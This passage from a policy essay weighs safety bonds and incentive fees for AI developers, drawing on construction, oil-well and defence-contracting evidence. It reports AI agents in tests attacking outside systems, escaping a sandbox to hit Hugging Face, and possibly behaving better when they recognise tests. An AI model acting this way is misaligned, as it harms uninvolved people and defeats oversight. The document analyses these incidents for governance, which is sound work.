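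Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year for a model, and the developer promises it $1 billion if the model's safeguard fails a laboratory test. An American court would probably refuse to award the $1 billion if the safeguard failed before anyone misused the model, because the bank would have lost little more than the cost of switching suppliers. The public has more at stake. In the earlier example, one false claim in a hundred led to a $200 billion disaster, an average of $2 billion of harm per false claim. But the public didn't sign the contract, and under the rule a court considers mainly the loss to the party that did. A government buyer would have a better argument, because it could say that it was bargaining for the public and that losses of this kind are exceptionally hard to prove.

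English courts are more flexible. Since 2015 they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to a party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In that year's leading judgment, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a car park, even though the operator had lost nothing.

A legislature can get around the rule by writing the bond and its forfeiture into a statute. American courts have often let a government keep an entire bond required by statute, if the statute clearly meant it as a penalty. Buyers can instead make the money part of the price. If a buyer agrees to pay $192 million, plus $8 million once the model passes, keeping the $8 million when the model fails isn't a penalty. So a purchase contract is enough for the smaller sums that a buyer holds back, but a billion-dollar bond that a developer can lose without having harmed anyone needs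 legislation.

### Proving that failures are rare

A test also has to be large enough to say something about rare failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is only 5 percent, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is below *p*. To find the value of *p* at which this happens, set

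(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

According to the statistical rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 tasks therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

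Pieces Technologies advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. Supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 patient summaries with no severe hallucinations. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each summary, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. A single severe hallucination would raise the number of summaries required to about 474,000. Broader claims are even harder to support. For a safety case that puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.1 percent a year, the same level of confidence would require about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

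The trials also have to represent real use, and tests of AI models often don't. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The developer also keeps changing the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and calls for findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A bond tied to 300,000 trials might need a new set after every major update.

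Catching a badly wrong claim takes far fewer trials than proving a true one. Suppose a developer claims one failure in 100,000, a laboratory runs 30,000 trials, and the developer forfeits its bond if there are three or more failures. If the claim is exactly true, the developer loses its bond less than half a percent of the time. If the real rate is one in 10,000, ten times what the developer claimed, it loses the bond about 58 percent of the time. The number of trials needed therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that must prove its claim to get its money back needs 300,000 clean trials, while a regulator that must disprove the claim can use a tenth as many but will miss many false claims.

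### When failures stay hidden

Missed failures weaken the incentive to take care. To allow for them, the earlier deterrence condition needs another term:

(fall in the chance of failure) × (chance that someone proves a failure) × (stake) > (cost of care).

The $1 billion stake in the earlier example therefore has to double if outsiders prove only half of all failures. It has to be about $1.7 billion at the laboratory's 58 percent, and $10 billion if outsiders prove one failure in ten. A larger stake makes the penalty rule harder to satisfy, because a court compares the stake with the loss from the failure before it and makes no allowance for undetected failures.

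Even developers that look for failures can miss them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of its models' actions in tests, and found three incidents in which models had broken into outsiders' systems. The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

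Anthropic disclosed both problems. A developer that stood to lose $2 billion from such a disclosure would have good reason to search less hard, so a larger stake may make failures less likely to come out. This is one of the best arguments against large bonds. A regulator could reduce the problem by charging less for failures that developers report themselves. Suppose it charged $1.1 billion for a failure the developer reported and $2.5 billion for one it hid. If outsiders would prove half of the hidden failures, hiding one would cost $1.25 billion on average, so the developer would do better to report it. But the developer would have to post a $2.5 billion bond, and it would still have little reason to look for failures it didn't yet know about.

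### Who would judge

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what a judge would have to work with. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

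It is hard to say what a trustee holding $1 billion should have done with that review. Anthropic would keep its money if the bond covered the conclusion that risk was low, but might well lose it if the bond covered the quality of the argument for that conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, and nobody would give a bonded company a veto over the decision on its own bond. Anthropic didn't use its veto, and it redacted nothing.

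METR had much more access for its next review, including to extensive private data, but its findings were no easier to base a payment on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even with that access, METR and Anthropic could disagree about whether a written threshold had been met.

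Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep information from other developers. An arbitrator could examine the evidence in private, as courts do with trade secrets. But METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, so an arbitrator would also have trouble interpreting it.

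Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to do this work, with secure access to information that the public can't see. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more private information and less need to take the company's word, and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
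- AAL-3 takes still less for granted.
- AAL-4 is thorough enough to rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. This is a serious objection to any bond on what happens inside a company, such as how well it monitors its models, because a developer with $1 billion at stake has more reason to deceive its auditor. It matters less for a bond on a safeguard's block rate, which a laboratory can measure through the same interface that customers use. The laboratory would still have to hide its identity, so that the developer couldn't give it a better-protected version of the model.

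The auditors would also need to be independent. The paper suggests that they disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Reti, Weil, Trout and Dattani are among its many co-authors, and their own proposals for bonds and insurance would need auditors of this kind.

### Would a bond have paid in July 2026?

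An incident last summer at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, is a good test case. From July 25 to 28, AI agents in cybersecurity tests acted against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. In a technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the institute counted 19 instances in 122 attempts. In the most severe case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into someone else's software, according to AISI (2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

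Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in general releases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

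Whether a bond would have paid depends entirely on its wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published a few weeks later, includes claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". The other wordings below are invented.

| What the bond covers | Would it have paid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's claim that expected harm is low | No | One harmless incident can't disprove a claim about average harm |
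| Damages that a court awards | No | Nobody had a known loss to sue over |
| Industry losses above $1 billion | No | The incident caused no known losses |
| A promise that the model won't attack outsiders with its safeguards on | No | The institute had switched them off |
| A promise that the model won't attack outsiders under any test conditions | Yes | Mythos 5 did so in some of its 43 runs |

Only the last promise would have cost Anthropic anything, and a developer would be reluctant to make it because the tester controls the test conditions. Anthropic could fairly say that the institute should not have connected an unprotected model to the internet, and the institute no longer does this as standard practice. If the bond paid the British government, the government would also profit from an incident that its own institute had helped to cause. A workable promise would have to specify the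 test conditions and pay someone other than the government.

The parties might also argue about what the model believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A bond should go further and not depend on the model's beliefs at all. It can list forbidden acts, such as sending code to an outside system, and a log will usually show whether the model committed one.

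OpenAI's assurance about secure sandboxes would have been much easier to enforce. If OpenAI had posted a bond on a promise that no agent would leave its test environment, the attack on Hugging Face would have triggered it, regardless of what the agents believed or how much damage they did. OpenAI ran the models itself, so it couldn't have blamed an outside tester for the test conditions.

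## Do bonds change conduct? Evidence from construction, oil wells and mines

Even a bond that would have paid out after the attack on Hugging Face might not have made OpenAI check its test environment more carefully beforehand. AI developers don't post such bonds, so there is no evidence from AI yet. But builders, oil drillers and mining companies have posted bonds for decades, and economists have studied what happened when governments introduced or dropped bond requirements.

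A bond can improve results through selection, when firms that can't get one leave the market and the remaining firms were already safer. It can also work through care, when the same firm behaves better because it has money at stake. Suppose 90 of 100 drillers cause one accident each per decade, and the other ten cause 11 each. If a bond drives out those ten, accidents fall from 200 to 90, though nobody drills more carefully. The difference matters for AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and most are far too rich for a bond to drive out.

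### Bonds on federal buildings

The United States has required bonds on federal construction since 1894, and the current law, the Miller Act, dates from 1935. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a builder with a contract above $150,000 must normally provide a payment bond, which protects its subcontractors and suppliers, and a performance bond, which protects the government and usually covers the full contract price. If the builder defaults, the surety (the company that issued the bond) can help it finish, bring in another builder or pay the government. The builder typically pays the surety 0.5 to 3 percent of the contract price and adds that to its bid.

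The Surety & Fidelity Association of America (2025), the sureties' trade body, published a study by the accounting firm EY that compared projects with and without bonds. The association reports that the bonded groups of projects EY modeled did better than the unbonded ones, even when EY assumed low default rates.

But sureties choose their clients. If they accept builders that default on 1 percent of projects and reject those that default on 5 percent, bonded projects will default a fifth as often, even if bonds don't change how anyone works. According to a footnote in the study, private owners may also ask for bonds on their riskier projects, which would instead make bonds look less useful than they are. The comparison therefore can't show whether bonds make builders more careful.

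The low default rate on federal projects, under 1 percent, is just as ambiguous. Some critics take it as a sign that the bonds waste money, but the rate may be low because of the bonds.

### What happened when small contracts lost their bonds

Giuffrida and Rovigatti's *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (2018) uses a better comparison. On October 1, 2010, the government raised the Miller Act threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 to account for inflation. Construction contracts between those amounts no longer needed a bond, for reasons unrelated to builders' performance.

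The same change also freed contracts of that size from much of the government's own paperwork, such as formal bidding procedures and cost reports. To separate the two effects, Giuffrida and Rovigatti used contracts for other services, which had never needed bonds and so lost only the paperwork. They measured how results changed for construction contracts between $100,000 and $150,000, compared with larger construction contracts, and then subtracted the same comparison for other services. The remainder should be the effect of the bond.

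Their main sample has 98,089 contracts from 2005 to 2015. They scored each one for time and for cost with the formula

score = planned amount / (planned amount + overrun),

so a 200-day job that finishes 50 days late scores 0.8. Dropping the bond worsened the time score by 9 percent and the cost score by 4.2 percent. At the average time score, a 200-day job takes 262 days with a bond, and the estimated effect of dropping the bond would stretch that to 287.

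*Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti 2022), the published version, estimates that bonds reduce delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. It estimates savings of about 4 percent of the federal construction budget after deducting the sureties' fees.

The result for costs is more reliable than the one for delays. In the 2018 paper, when the comparison group is contracts of $50,000 to $100,000, the effect on delays shrinks by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero, while the effect on costs grows slightly. But among contracts that ran over budget, the average overrun was smaller without a bond, which doesn't fit the other findings. The study measures only whether a job was late or over budget, which is little evidence of whether the building was safe. The contracts were also very small by the standards of AI.

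Giuffrida and Rovigatti also looked for signs that sureties affect which firms win contracts. If sureties mainly keep weak firms out, new firms should have started winning contracts after 2010, whereas if they mainly supervise builders, the same firms should have kept winning and done worse work. In the affected band, 37 builders won contracts both before and after the change, 336 won only before, and 165 only after. About 15 percent of the newcomers had previously won only smaller contracts, compared with 5 and 10 percent in two periods when the threshold didn't move.

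This is only weak evidence that sureties had been keeping some firms out. Turnover was high in every period, and the newcomers' past record was almost as good as that of the firms they replaced, with an average time score of 0.80 compared with 0.82. The 2022 paper credits both selection and monitoring but calls the evidence for them suggestive.

Unlike the bonds, which improved performance, the paperwork made it worse. Dropping it improved time scores by 7.2 percent and cost scores by 5.3 percent, and almost all the gains came at government offices with poor track records. This modestly supports having checks done by someone whose own money is at risk, at least where the work is as easy to inspect as a building.

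### Why nearly bankrupt firms bid low

Theory gives good reason to expect selection in construction. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) models builders that are equally skilled but have different amounts of money. Suppose a project will cost either $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability, and the builder finds out which only after starting. A rich builder bids $100 million, the average cost. A builder with no assets can bid $80 million, because it breaks even if the cost is low and declares bankruptcy if the cost is high. A builder with $10 million bids $90 million, because it will either gain $10 million or lose the $10 million it has.

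The weakest builder therefore wins, and the client has a one in two chance of getting an unfinished building. Having more bidders makes this outcome more likely. If one builder in ten is weak, the chance that at least one bidder is weak is 19 percent with two bidders and 65 percent with ten.

In the model, a performance bond stops financially weak builders from undercutting the others, because the surety finds out how much money each builder has and charges the weak ones more. With a $40 million bond, every builder in the example submits the same bid, which is $102 million if the surety could have earned 5 percent elsewhere on the money backing the bond. A weak builder may still win, but then the surety makes sure the building gets finished.

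A bond for the full contract price, as American law usually requires, would raise the bids to about $105 million without making the client any safer. Calveras and colleagues conclude that the American practice can be excessive. In their model, the best size for a bond depends on how uncertain the cost is, not on the average cost. By the same reasoning, a regulator should demand a bigger bond for a doubtful safety claim than for a well-tested one, even if the two AI models cost the same to build.

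A letter of credit doesn't have this effect. The bank requires the builder to pledge assets covering the whole sum, so it takes no risk and has no reason to find out whether the builder can do the job. Calveras and colleagues add that pledging assets makes the builder more likely to go bankrupt. A surety that demanded full collateral from an AI developer would have no more reason than the bank to investigate, and the public would learn little more from its guarantee than that the developer had the money.

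*Procurement and accidents* applies the same reasoning to projects that might injure outsiders, and describes a "liability curse". Suppose a project has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a new law makes the builder pay for it. A rich builder adds $5 million to its bid. A builder with only $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it adds $500,000. The stricter law gives the poorer builder a $4.5 million advantage. The paper suggests surety bonds as one remedy. The Trump administration's preference for liability could have the same effect on AI if developers with few assets compete against developers with many.

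Bidders for radio frequencies have gambled in the same way as small builders. In 1996 the American government auctioned frequencies for about $10 billion and let the winners pay later. Many had bid more than they could afford, counting on renegotiation or bankruptcy, and several did go bankrupt. An AI developer running out of money would be in a similar position. If it releases a model early and nothing goes wrong, it may survive. If something does go wrong, its owners lose a company that was failing anyway.

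Bonds can also keep out firms that would have done good work. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* (2026) reports a widespread belief that the Miller Act needlessly limits the number of women- and minority-owned businesses that win federal contracts.

### The Texas oil bond

The best evidence on whether bonds prevent harm comes from Texas. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak into the groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a small company may prefer to go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. A well with no surviving owner is called an orphan well.

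In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to hold a bond or similar cover. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on an operator's ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to study the law's effects.

This was possible because Texas phased in the law over a year. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003, and firms couldn't change the renewal months the state had assigned. In any month of that year, Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not, while oil prices and everything else were the same for both. For results that had to be measured before and after the change, he used Louisiana as a check.

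Most Texas operators were small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* lists 8,235 of them. A fifth had annual revenue below about $27,000, in 2010 dollars, and only a fifth had more than about $1 million. Many of the smallest firms left when the rule took effect, while the largest were barely affected.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
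|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

(Each year runs from March to February, and the table covers firms that were producing before 1997.) The rule raised the share of firms leaving that year by five to seven percentage points. The increase is 7.5 points when Louisiana is used as the comparison, so a national shock to the oil industry doesn't explain the departures.

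Most wells stayed open when their owners left. The smallest three-fifths of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases (rights to drill on a piece of land) that year, compared with 9 percent in the years just before and after. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9 percent to 12.8 percent. The transfers came mainly in the two months before a firm's renewal date and in the renewal month, which is strong evidence that the bond caused them. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms, and some of the lost production came from expensive wells that may have done more harm than good.

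Firms that went out of business left about 16 orphan wells a month in total before the rule and about three afterwards. Part of that fall could reflect fewer firms closing, but the number of orphan wells per lease these firms had operated also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025.

Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 percent after allowing for what happened in Louisiana.

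These last two results are less certain. The fall in violations is only just large enough to rule out chance. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the figures cover the whole state and don't show whether the firms with new bonds improved. He also measures both changes from June 2001, when the law passed, although no firm had to comply until March 2002. Drillers may have cleaned up early because they knew an insurer would soon look at their record, but something else may have changed that summer. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

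### Did the remaining drillers take more care?

Selection clearly explains part of the improvement in Texas, since weak firms left and stronger ones took over their wells. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain everything. Before the rule, about 8 percent of departing firms left at least one orphan well, and afterwards about 3 percent did. In a group of 100 firms at the earlier rate, eight would eventually leave an orphan well, and the rule would drive out six more firms than usual. For selection alone to bring the share down to 3 percent, five of those six would have to be among the eight.

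That's possible, since the firms that left were the weakest, but the rule applied to every firm, so it is more likely that some of the survivors also changed their behavior. The bond gave a company that shut down more reason to plug its wells or find a buyer for them.

Among the largest fifth of firms, the number of orphan wells per lease also fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. These firms had left few orphan wells to begin with. The theory of judgment-proof firms predicts both results. A company with $30 million can't escape a $71,000 plugging bill by going bankrupt, so it had good reason to plug its wells even before the law changed.

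### Bonds that cover a fraction of the bill

The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that Texas still has nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive wells, and that at least eight orphan wells burst with brine between October 2024 and May 2025. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up the orphan wells at a record $202 million.

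The main weakness is that the bonds are too small. An operator that bonds its wells one at a time posts $2 per foot of depth, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow*. In 2024 the state estimated that plugging cost about $16 per foot on average, and more than $46 in one part of West Texas. Larger operators can post even less per well by covering all their wells with a single bond. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* puts that bond at $250,000 for any operator with 100 or more wells. That is $2,500 per well for a company with 100 wells and $250 for one with 1,000.

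On federal land, an operator can cover all its wells in a state with one bond of at least $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). The government can ask for more if it expects trouble. Plugging a well and restoring the land around it costs $71,000 on average, so the minimum bond pays for about seven wells. An operator with 200 wells that posts the minimum puts up $2,500 per well. If it has no other assets, it saves $68,500 per well by walking away.

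Taxpayers pay for much of the rest. Congress has set aside $4.7 billion for orphan wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* used state data to estimate that plugging and cleaning up the country's unplugged wells would cost the government $151.3 billion.

A single bond for everything a company owns would work poorly for AI. If a developer posted $1 billion to cover all its safety claims, each new model would leave less money behind each claim, and the first failure might use up the whole bond, leaving nothing to forfeit if other claims failed.

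*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) follows hundreds of thousands of oil and gas well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Owners tend to sell wells as the wells age and earn less, and the least valuable wells are especially likely to go to the least valuable companies. Wells that change hands produce about as much as similar wells that don't, but their owners are less likely to plug them. The Texas law moved wells toward stronger companies in 2002, but ordinary sales tend to move old wells toward weaker ones. An AI developer could similarly sell an outdated model to a company with few assets. A regulator could guard against that by holding the seller's bond until the buyer has posted its own.

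Coal mining shows the risk of relying on a company's balance sheet. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but regulators let some of the largest back that guarantee with only their own promise to pay, a practice called self-bonding. When coal prices fell, several of those companies, including Peabody Energy and Arch Coal, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, which made their promises least reliable just when the public was most likely to need them.

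Self-bonding would probably appeal to AI developers, because it ties up no capital and the richest of them would easily pass any financial test. But a serious accident that made the money due could also ruin the developer by driving away its customers and investors. A regulator that had accepted the developer's accounts as proof that it could pay would have to collect the money after those customers and investors had left.

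Companies can also avoid paying by never admitting that they have finished. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* describes fossil fuel companies' long-running efforts to dodge or delay their clean-up duties, which have left dozens of "zombie" mines in Kentucky. Many inactive wells in Texas are in a similar position, and Texas will begin enforcing stricter rules on them in September 2027 under a new law. Fixed test dates in an AI bond would make this kind of delay harder, provided that the developer couldn't postpone the tests.

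James Boyd concluded in a 2001 review that American assurance rules had worked fairly well on the whole but often required too little. One reason is that the companies that pay for a bond notice its cost immediately and complain to legislators, while the taxpayers it protects may not get a bill for 30 years. Small operators can also truthfully say that a full bond would put them out of business. And a bond fixed in dollars covers less each year as costs rise, while raising it takes a political fight. All of these pressures would exist in AI, where the companies are richer and lobby at least as hard. A formula written into the law would help, because the size of the bond could then follow the estimated harm without a new vote.

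### What carries over to a few rich developers

The selection effect would probably apply only to financially weak AI developers. A surety might refuse to bond a struggling start-up or a subsidiary set up with hardly any money, and keeping such firms away from dangerous models would be useful. But Google and Meta resemble the largest fifth of Texas drillers, which paid for their bonds and kept drilling.

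Driving a developer out of the market might not make AI safer. In Texas, the firms that took over the wells had better environmental records than the ones that left. Nobody has shown that the richest AI developers are also the safest, and agents from OpenAI, one of the largest, attacked Hugging Face. Oil wells also have to stay in Texas, whereas an American bond could push an AI developer out of the country, or push customers toward a foreign model without a bond. The danger would then be outside the regulator's reach.

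For the care effect, whether an AI developer resembles a small Texas driller depends on what the bond covers. If it covers a $200 billion disaster, a developer worth $10 billion does resemble one, because the most it can lose is a twentieth of the harm it might cause. The Texas evidence suggests that such firms respond to a bond, but probably no developer could post one anywhere near $200 billion.

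The same developer is rich relative to a $1 billion bond on a narrow safety claim. Such a bond could still change its behavior, even though the Texas bonds hardly changed that of large drillers. Those drillers already had to pay for plugging their wells, and the bond only made sure that the state could collect. A bond on a safety claim would create an obligation to pay that AI developers mostly don't have today.

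None of the studies tests this directly. The argument for bonding rich developers therefore rests mostly on comparing the cost of taking care with the expected loss. A developer racing its rivals may consider a month's delay a bigger loss than forfeiting the bond.

Bonds have also worked best where failure is easy to see, as with an unfinished building or an unplugged well. The Texas evidence therefore provides much stronger support for a bond on the claim that an AI agent will stay inside its test environment than for a bond on a developer's overall judgment that its models are safe.

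## Do incentive fees and warranties buy safety or better scores?

An unplugged well is hard to disguise, so a driller that wants its bond back has to plug it. A safety score is easier to manipulate. If a contract pays an AI developer for a high score, the developer can make its model safer or look for an easier way to raise the score. Governments have tied contractors' pay to measured results for decades, in work ranging from road repairs to nuclear waste. How well this has worked has depended heavily on what they measured and who measured it.

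### Two tasks and one reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. It starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students the test answers.

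A similar problem could arise in AI safety. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between blocking known attacks, which an outside laboratory measures, and following up strange results, which no outsider sees. Without a bonus, the team doesn't mind how it divides the time, so it will spend 50 hours on each if the buyer asks. If the buyer pays a bonus for the measured score, the team earns most by spending all 100 hours on known attacks, which raises the score but leaves no time to follow up strange results.

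Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a homeowner who hires a remodeling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, and the contractor finds both kinds of effort equally hard, the best contract is a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time. They think this explains why such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and the client can check its quality.

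Most tasks compete less sharply than that. For a contractor that doesn't mind risk, the general formula in the paper comes down to

best reward per measured hour = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the buyer of another hour on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour spent blocking known attacks prevents $1,000 of expected harm and an hour spent investigating strange results prevents $3,000. If each extra hour on attacks displaces 12 minutes of the other work, *d* is 0.2 and the best reward is $400. If it displaces 20 minutes, the best reward is zero. If it displaces more than 20 minutes, any bonus for the score makes the public less safe, even if the laboratory measures the score perfectly.

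Some work helps with both tasks. Better logging, for example, makes it easier to block attacks and to investigate strange results. In that case *d* is negative and the buyer should pay more than $1,000. The formula also assumes that the developer does some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, which is probably true of a company with a reputation to protect.

Strong rewards are also safer when the worker owns the asset that the unmeasured work protects. A fast-food franchise owner keeps at least 90 percent of sales, and looks after the restaurant because they own its long-term value. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, since they might raise this year's figures by neglecting the restaurant. An AI developer is only partly like the franchise owner, because it owns its reputation but not the hospitals and power grids that a bad model could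 damage.

### Roads that opened sooner

Time incentives have clearly worked in highway construction. In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) studied contracts that California's transportation department awarded between 2003 and 2008. The department awarded some of them on both price and speed, in what it called A+B auctions. Suppose one builder bids $20 million and 200 days, another bids $21 million and 120 days, and the department values each day of delay to drivers at $20,000. The first bid counts as $24 million and the second as $23.4 million, so the faster builder wins. It then pays for each day it runs past 120.

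Builders with time incentives finished 30 to 40 percent faster than builders on otherwise similar contracts, and the gain to commuters exceeded the extra cost. Lewis and Bajari estimate that using the most efficient version of these incentives in every contract would have produced a gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22 percent of the contracts' total value.

The department chose which jobs got incentives, so part of the difference might come from the jobs themselves. A related study, Lewis and Bajari's *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, makes that less worrying. It uses data from Minnesota road contracts, including the hours crews worked each day, and shows moral hazard in how hard contractors worked. This is a reason to think that builders respond to time incentives with real effort as well as better paperwork.

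A road opening is an unusually good basis for an incentive fee. Drivers want the road open, so the measure is close to the result that matters, and anyone can see whether the road has opened. A builder could still hurry by laying poor asphalt, but an inspector can test for that. Few measures of AI safety have all these advantages.

### Award fees that nearly everyone earned

The Pentagon had much less success with award fees, which depend on officials' judgment. The main evidence is *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The report sampled 93 of 597 large contracts with award or incentive fees at random, and estimated that the Pentagon had paid $8 billion in award fees on these contracts regardless of how the programs turned out. The median contractor got 90 percent of the available fee.

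Government Executive's *Defense rewarded contractors despite poor performance* (2005) describes two of the worst cases. The Comanche helicopter ran 33 months late and $3.7 billion over its planned cost, but its contractor received $202.5 million in award fees. A missile-detection satellite system nearly doubled in cost, and its contractor received $160.4 million.

Officials rarely withheld much of the available fee. Contractors got 70 percent or less of it in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent. In about half of the award-fee contracts, officials also gave contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed, worth $669 million in total.

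These contractors could score well without cheating, even if their programs failed, because officials often judged them on things that had little to do with whether the weapon worked, such as how promptly managers responded to feedback or delivered data. One exception was the Airborne Laser, for which the Missile Defense Agency tied some of the fee to a successful demonstration of the system.

The Pentagon also contributed to the overruns by often starting programs with immature technology and unrealistic budgets, which no contractor's effort could fix. GAO had no comparison group of similar programs without fees, so the study can't show what the fees achieved. It does show that the fees varied too little to be much of an incentive. If a board gave a careful AI developer 96 percent of an $8 million safety fee and a careless one 90 percent, the careless developer would earn only $480,000 less.

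Later reforms stopped some of the waste. The White House budget office told agencies in 2007 to link fees to results and limit second chances. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) estimated that limiting second chances in eight defense programs would save more than $450 million. But other agencies were slow to follow. One Energy Department office used a scale that allowed up to 84 percent of the fee for work below expectations, and a health department contract rewarded a call center for keeping enough staff on duty, which is easier to measure than whether callers got help. Federal rules have since banned second chances and payment for unsatisfactory work.

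By the time of GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017), those two practices had disappeared from the nine award-fee contracts it examined. Contractors still earned 90 percent of the available money on the eight contracts with figures. They may have deserved it, since these were mostly modest service contracts, including one to run childcare on military bases. But the Pentagon couldn't tell whether the fees had improved anything, because it didn't collect the necessary data.

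Award fees were meant to reward the kinds of care that formulas don't measure, but the officials who judged that care were reluctant to give low ratings. A buyer that uses an award fee for AI safety should therefore give the decision to someone who did not choose the developer and does not need the project to succeed.

### Formulas with better results

Incentive fees leave less room for leniency because a formula sets the payment. Even so, about half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts in the 2005 review missed or were likely to miss their target price. Results were better in the 2017 review, where 15 of the 21 contracts with usable figures were heading for costs below target, and the group as a whole was about 5 percent below.

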